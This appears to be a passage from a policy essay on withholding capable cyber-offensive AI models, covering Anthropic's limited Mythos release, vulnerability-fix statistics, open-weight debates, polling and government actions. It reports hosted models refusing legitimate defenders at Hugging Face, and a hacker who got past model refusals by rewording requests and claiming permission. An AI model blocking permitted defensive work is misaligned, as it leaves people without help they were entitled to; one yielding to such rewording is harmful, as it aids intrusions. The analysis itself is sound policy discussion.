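Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and T is the length of the head start in years. Commey assumes μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. With λ at 0.95, a head start of two months succeeds 32 per cent of the time, six months 60 per cent and one year 70 per cent. Even an endless head start would succeed only 72 per cent of the time, because some adversaries find a substitute before defenders are ready.

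Speeding up defenders can therefore help more than lengthening their head start. Doubling the head start from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 80 per cent. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

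Anthropic tried something close to this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software. On 7 April it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations but not to the public. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June it announced access for about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

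Anthropic never released the weights. Its public version, Claude Fable 5, blocked cyber work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. In August, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company began offering the newer Mythos 5 through security tools. Customers of these tools might receive a suggested fix but couldn't ask the model for an attack.

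The head start therefore lasts until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have one within 6 to 12 months. One rival, OpenAI, was already close. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, was well ahead of the earlier trend in cyber skills. But GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so OpenAI could still refuse or monitor attackers.

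In the first weeks, up to 22 May, the defenders Anthropic had chosen as partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. The table compares the counts for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic and Coopersmith, 2026) with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

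| Vulnerabilities in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible ones found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by them | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports that led to a fix doubled, but the number without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week over this period, while Anthropic reported about 150 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling anyone. But a published fix protects only the users who install it.

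The main shortage is of people to check and fix the flaws. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now receives about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy. Much useful defence was therefore possible without the withheld model.

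The head start also reached few of the people who needed it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had chosen about 200 organisations.

### When safeguards refuse defenders

A provider's safeguards can also delay defenders who already have access. After the break-in of July 2026, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Commey reports that the company's staff finished the work on records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker using GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards, but that defenders have a tested model of their own ready for emergencies.

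Attackers can have less trouble getting a model's help. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission, and the model helped him.

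These are only two cases, and they involved different requests and perhaps different models. Still, they suggest that a provider can't reliably separate attack from defence by reading requests, because the two often look the same. Checking who the user is should work better. Anthropic has a programme that relaxes some safeguards for vetted security professionals, but a small organisation in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

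### Limit the spread

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and they would keep the most dangerous models from spreading at all. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider tight security for model weights and limits on open release essential to most plans for a halt. They also describe a plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to keep advanced AI from rogue actors, partly through chip export controls.

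The best argument for restrictions is that governments can relax them later but can't undo a release. This argument is strongest if a model could help cause a catastrophe, because even a few more misusers might then be too many. Another argument is that most people obey the law. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that an international ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it covers researchers and companies, who have more to lose than criminals do.

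The best reply is that withholding a model delays attackers only until a developer in another country releases a comparable one. MIRI's researchers accept this, so they want an international agreement. But some violations of such an agreement would be very hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing power of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop.

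Counting attacks by unskilled people before and after the release of a capable open-weight model would help to show how strongly the threat from opportunists supports withholding models. If such attacks hardly rose, that threat would be a weaker reason to withhold them. Even good evidence from cyber attacks might not apply to biological weapons, because one successful biological attack could do far more damage and defenders need much longer to prepare.

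### Use the delay to adapt

Anthropic argues that even a temporary restriction is worthwhile if defenders use the time. The Firefox fixes are its best evidence. Defenders can also expand their ability to repair software during the delay. Lightwell, a project run by the software companies IBM and Red Hat, has fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

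Critics reply that defenders have gained much less than Anthropic implies. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings using weaker public models and good supporting software. If attackers can do the same, withholding Mythos delayed them less than it seemed to. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was still a real improvement, though better methods may explain part of the difference.

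VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes by November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared that count with Anthropic's 629 and found that VulnCheck had used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list. Anthropic's count includes every fix that maintainers have published, whether or not they answered the report. Both counts leave out fixes that partners such as Microsoft made privately in their own products, so the true total is probably much higher.

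VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic said. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time. Both companies have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

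It is better to judge a head start by the share of serious flaws that users have closed by the time attackers get a comparable model than by the number of flaws found. Cornelißen's project suggests that careful checking can raise that share a lot. It reported 120 flaws, each with evidence that maintainers could follow, and they have fixed 80 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic's reports. However, the project covered only 15 pieces of software.

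### Rely on resilience

Uren thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would put the effort into better security. Aspen Digital also wants the US government to put less effort into restricting models and more into giving defenders tools and training.

Their best argument is that open-weight models will soon be good enough for most attacks, whatever American companies withhold. Better security helps against attacks using any model, including models that nobody has heard of yet, and security could improve a lot. According to figures cited by Aspen Digital, attackers exploit vulnerabilities less than a day after disclosure on average, while the median time to fully fix the flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32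 to 43 days. The first figure covers only flaws that attackers chose to exploit, so most organisations have longer than a day to fix most flaws.

A recent test shows why resilience may not be enough. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's announcement on 1 December that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's most sensitive part in every completed run. The better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed about 15 hours and $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

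The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake let the models skip a step. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test simulated an attacker whom access limits had failed to stop. A real attacker would have to get round those limits or wait for an open-weight model that can carry out the same attack.

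Repeating the test with human defenders and all the usual protections would help governments decide how far to rely on resilience. They can worry less about who has the models if well-protected networks withstand the attacks, but delaying access by even a few months could be valuable if those networks are breached almost as easily as the ones in the original test.

### Restriction pushes use out of sight

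Gomes goes further than Uren and argues that restrictions may make things worse by pushing people towards services and computers that nobody monitors. He expects this mainly where governments offer no supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computers.

Legitimate users in poorer countries may lose the most. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had data centres with chips suitable for AI. People elsewhere can download a small open-weight model and run it on ordinary computers. Without that option, they would depend on foreign companies that could cut them off.

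The best reply is that many people give up instead of moving elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model through a monitored service, and the provider catches 300 of them. The other 700 succeed. If the government closes the service and 600 people give up, 400 carry on undetected, but if only 200 give up, 800 do. Assuming the alternative works as well, closing the service increases undetected misuse only if the share who give up is smaller than the share the provider was catching.

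Uren's account of the hacker suggests that providers sometimes catch very little, which weakens Gomes's case because there is less oversight to lose. Italian programmers' output fell during the ChatGPT ban, which suggests that many casual users do give up. But Chinese scientists kept using ChatGPT despite being blocked, and people planning an attack may be at least as persistent. A ban on open-weight models also can't make private use much less visible, since nobody monitors the users of those models now.

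Gomes would rather leave models open and put the controls in the chips that run them. A chip could, for example, keep a verifiable record of large training runs. This might preserve access for most people, but it is a long way off. Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based monitoring their lowest grade for technical readiness in 2025. Such monitoring would also not cover the ordinary chips people already own.

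To test the displacement argument, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a restriction and record how many stop, how many switch to another monitored service, and how many move to an unmonitored one.

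## Why do governments and the public support or resist limits on capable models?

Most Americans want the government to check powerful AI models before companies release them. Pollsters have asked much less about open-weight models, the subject governments and companies argue about most. The US government encouraged open models in 2025, then forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted ones in 2026. China promotes open weights abroad but controls what chatbots tell people at home. In both countries, security concerns are hard to separate from commercial rivalry.

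### What Americans tell pollsters

Most recent polls on access to AI are American, and groups that campaign for regulation paid for several of them. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours caution, surveyed 1,228 people for *AIPI Toplines* (2025) and 1,007 likely voters for *AI Toplines* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) surveyed 750 Republican voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

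| Poll | Limit | Alternative | For the limit | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Release only after a government board certifies the model | No regulation of developers | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government testing for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% |
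| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversaries | Oppose | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| ARI, May 2026 | Power to delay a model that experts find dangerous | No such power | 81% | 8% | 10% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Power to block a model found to pose a risk | Oppose | 81% | 19% | Not offered |

People preferred certification by a board, which is close to a licence, by ten to one, but only because the alternative was no regulation of developers at all. They preferred required review to voluntary review by three to one. The two 81 per cent results are less impressive than they look, since both questions assume somebody has already found the model dangerous.

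ARI also asked Republicans to choose between a safety review like the one for new medicines (50 per cent), government approval before release (41 per cent) and "neither" (9 per cent). Adding the first two to report 91 per cent support would be misleading, because the question did not offer voluntary testing. When another question in the same poll offered required, voluntary or no testing, 71 per cent chose required testing.

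A survey with a better sample gave a similar result. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel recruited by random sampling and found that 68 per cent of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 per cent thought it had done too much. But the question didn't mention access to models, and people could want more regulation mainly to protect jobs or privacy.

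### Where opinion is thin

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but lost to required safeguards by 66 to 21. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets the support for a ban as mostly a rejection of having no rules, which seems right.

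Small changes in a poll's wording can also look like changes in opinion. The share of people who prioritised keeping powerful AI from America's enemies over developers' freedom rose from 52 per cent in January 2025 to 71 per cent in June 2026. But the later poll added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the option about America's enemies, and it sampled only likely voters.

People are less sure about limits when a question mentions China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted to keep safety and data rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 voters whether limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let a country like China lead. Only 43 per cent thought limited regulation was the bigger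 risk, while 33 per cent chose strict rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind.

Concern about China doesn't always outweigh support for stricter rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters still preferred stricter rules when told China might take the lead. One reason may be that many Americans think China is already ahead in AI. In June, 36 per cent told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was, and only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it.

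Many people have no opinion on particular cases. A week after the government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, Verasight's poll asked people who they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe. The government was chosen by 30 per cent and Anthropic by 14 per cent, but 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the case to answer.

Few recent national polls ask whether companies should be free to publish a model's weights. The AI Policy Institute reported in one of its first polls that voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models, and Time reported similar doubts in the institute's 2024 poll. But Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* found that nearly everyone who commented in a public consultation wanted to keep access to open models. People who comment in consultations usually know the subject and often have a stake in it, while many poll respondents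 may never have heard of open weights.

People's behaviour doesn't always match their survey answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores in early 2025.

### What the US government did

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models. It let developers decide whether to publish weights and argued that American open models could become global standards, which would give the United States influence abroad. It also noted that start-ups could use open models without depending on one supplier, and that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately.

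An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before public release, so they could examine them. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Export controls normally stop goods at a border, but this one applied to people using a model over the internet.

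The Commerce Department acted quickly and with little outside scrutiny. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the government didn't publish the order when it took effect. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. A gun ban, by contrast, is normally a published law or regulation that applies to everyone.

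The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In October, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the executive order said.

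Fortune (2026) reported that in July the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on a huge scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that these complaints are about false accounts and smuggled chips, not about publishing weights. He also doubts that a ban on downloads would survive in court. American sanctions law exempts informational materials, and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Adding Moonshot to a trade blacklist would restrict what Americans could sell to it but wouldn't stop them from downloading its model. The government would have a better chance of restricting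 services and transactions, such as federal contracts or paid hosting.

### China and the European Union

China's government supports the export of open-weight models, although it has considered limiting access to the best ones. Krikorian describes a contest in which the United States is betting on control and China on wide adoption. If companies abroad build products on Chinese models, Chinese developers gain influence over technical standards and may gain future customers.

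Moonshot had a more immediate reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing the model because it didn't have enough computing power. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the users Moonshot couldn't. A Chinese developer that can't buy enough advanced chips therefore has more to gain from publishing its weights than an American developer that can.

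Within China, the government mainly regulates services. Özcan and colleagues write that its 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models but concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow state content rules, and many must register it and pass a security assessment. A developer that only publishes weights for foreign users is much less affected by these rules. This policy makes sense if the government is mainly worried about what its own citizens might read.

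Chinese state media present American restrictions as protectionism. In *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), 90 per cent of 4,717 respondents to an online poll thought the United States was trying to keep control of AI and wasn't really worried about security. Anyone who visited CGTN's foreign-language sites could take part, so the poll is evidence of Beijing's message but doesn't measure world opinion.

The European Union (EU) treats open models more leniently up to a point. Its AI Act exempts their developers from some documentation duties, but not if a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold can miss capable models. A common rule of thumb is:

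training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

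A voluntary code published in July 2025 advises developers of open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues note that it emphasizes pre-release safeguards more for open models because they are hard to monitor afterwards. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, reportedly agreed to follow the code.

European governments also have reason to fear dependence on foreign suppliers. The June order cut off everyone outside the United States, including allies, from two leading models overnight. No government can cut off access to a model that European companies have already downloaded. The United States probably made open-weight models, including Chinese ones, more attractive by using its control over hosted models.

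### The case for limits

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish, while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. The least careful developer then decides for everyone whether such a model is released. Voluntary restraint can't solve this problem, because the careful company loses customers and the public gains little protection, but a rule that covers every developer could.

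Supporters of limits argue that waiting for proof of catastrophe would be a mistake. Users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and ordinary tests may not detect the change. The absence of a disaster so far may only mean that earlier models weren't capable enough to cause one.

People who want limits don't necessarily want every model closed. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, proposes stricter conditions as models become more capable. Developers might eventually give the weights of some models only to verified users with an approved purpose. This resembles a gun licence with a "genuine reason" test, but one leak would be much more serious. If 100 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing them, the chance of at least one leak is:

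1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The scheme would therefore need very few holders or very good security. It could still be useful if a leak happened late enough for defenders to prepare.

The public seems to share many of these fears. In the Verasight poll, 51 per cent of respondents were very concerned about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure, and 48 per cent about biological or chemical weapons. Only 25 per cent were very concerned about falling behind China.

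### The case for open access

Small companies worry about the price and supply of AI. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a July letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The letter called a ban on foreign models "a tax on intelligence", because rivals abroad could still use them. In a survey of Y Combinator's own network, nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products, though this may overstate how common open models are among small companies in general.

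Larger companies made a similar argument two days later in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Microsoft rents out servers.

Privacy is another reason to want the weights. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential records to an AI company. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), 90 per cent of Americans are concerned about how large corporations collect and use their data. Researchers also need weights to examine how a model works or to repeat an experiment after the provider has withdrawn the model.

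Concentration of power may be the objection with the widest appeal. Axios reports that 71 per cent of the 1,275 adults in the same survey thought large technology companies had too much power, and fewer than one in five trusted them to manage AI. A trade group for smaller technology companies paid for the survey. A week before publishing it, the group had written to the government to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. But distrust of large technology companies doesn't necessarily imply support for open weights, since it could also lead someone to want stricter government control.

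Stout wants companies to police access to their hosted models instead, since they can see suspicious accounts and large-scale copying. This is a good way to counter distillation, but it does nothing to stop a person from misusing an open-weight model on a private computer.

A ban is also hard to define in practice. The Atlantic Council asks whether one would cover a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a modified version on a server in Europe. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, but a broad one could cover products whose makers barely know which model they started from.

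### Do leading companies want rules that shut out rivals?

In the Verasight poll, 43 per cent of American respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, by favouring established companies and blocking competition. Only 9 per cent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 15 per cent saw both motives equally and 33 per cent weren't sure.

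Limits on AI models can protect established companies from competition. If safety testing costs $10 million a model, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while a company with revenue of $20 million spends half. Stout argues that banning open-weight models would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat". Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) notes that American AI companies want the government to regulate distillation by Chinese rivals. Such a rule would protect the American companies' revenue even if it did not improve safety.

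OpenAI's position is mixed. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". But Fortune reports that its president, Greg Brockman, opposed a ban on Chinese open models. Anthropic's chief executive also opposes banning American companies from using them. Their opposition suggests that shutting out rivals is not the companies' only aim, since a ban would have helped them do that. They may also have feared that officials would use the same powers on them, as happened to Anthropic in June.

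Whether a rule is good depends less on a company's motives for proposing it than on whether it binds that company, exempts small developers of less capable models, and requires independent testing. A rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow would deserve suspicion even if its supporters were sincere.

### How the reasons compare with those for weapons

Self-protection matters in both debates, but different people make the argument. Most American gun owners want a gun to protect themselves. In the AI debate, it is mostly companies and security experts who argue that open models protect everyone. Stout thinks a $200-a-month subscription can't secure billions of devices, while free models that run locally might. But few voters are likely to feel personally unsafe because they can't download a model.

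Distrust of the state is weaker in the AI debate because people distrust the companies too. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 per cent of voters saw big technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47 per cent saw government as the greater threat. In 2019, 58 per cent had named government. Still, FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, found that 72 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation of AI, the same share as were concerned about the everyday use of AI.

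People also don't always side with the government against a company. Verasight found that 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15 per cent wanted companies to have it. But in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, most respondents would let companies limit how others use their AI. These views are compatible, because many people may want someone other than the user to be able to refuse certain uses.

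A broad limit on AI would burden far more lawful users than a gun law does. Only 21 per cent of adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey had not used AI in the past month, whereas about one in 33 people in New South Wales has a gun licence. But a ban on Chinese open weights would directly affect few ordinary users. In the Verasight poll, 3 per cent of people who had heard of any AI tool had used DeepSeek in the past month. More may use Chinese models without knowing it, for example through a company's customer support.

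AI users also don't oppose regulation the way gun owners oppose bans. In the Annenberg survey, 63 per cent of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71 per cent of people who hadn't used AI. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 34-point gap between American gun owners and non-owners on assault-style weapons. The comparison is inexact because the AI question wasn't about taking anything away from users. Heavy users might answer differently if a ban covered the model they rely on.

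Party matters more than AI use, as it does with guns. In the same survey, 80 per cent of Democrats but only 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The AI Policy Institute found much smaller gaps on specific safety rules. The wording may partly explain why the gaps differ, because asking whether the government has done enough invites Republicans to defend a Republican administration.

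Governments have also responded to shocks in AI, but so far these have been demonstrations of what models can do, not massacres. The June order followed a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, and talk of a ban on Chinese models followed Kimi K3. Public opinion hardly moved. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 per cent in the spring to 68 per cent in June and July, which could easily be chance. Support for stricter gun laws, by contrast, jumped after the Buffalo and Uvalde shootings. An AI attack that killed many people might have a similar effect.

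Differences between countries' rules are a bigger obstacle to limiting AI than to limiting guns. A country with strict gun laws may worry about smuggling, but not about falling behind its neighbours. With AI, governments fear both that foreign models will get in and that foreign developers will overtake their own. Americans are fairly open to addressing this through international cooperation. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55 per cent supported shared international safety standards and 26 per cent opposed them. Among Republican voters polled by ARI, 77 per cent supported President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, though the question listed only benefits to the US.

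The comparison with weapons is weakest on rights and traditions. Some activists claim a right to AI, but few people grew up with capable models, and no large group of voters yet chooses a party on this issue alone. Opposition to limits on AI therefore comes mainly from companies, researchers and start-ups. That could change as more people build their work around downloaded models, because a ban would take away something they already have.
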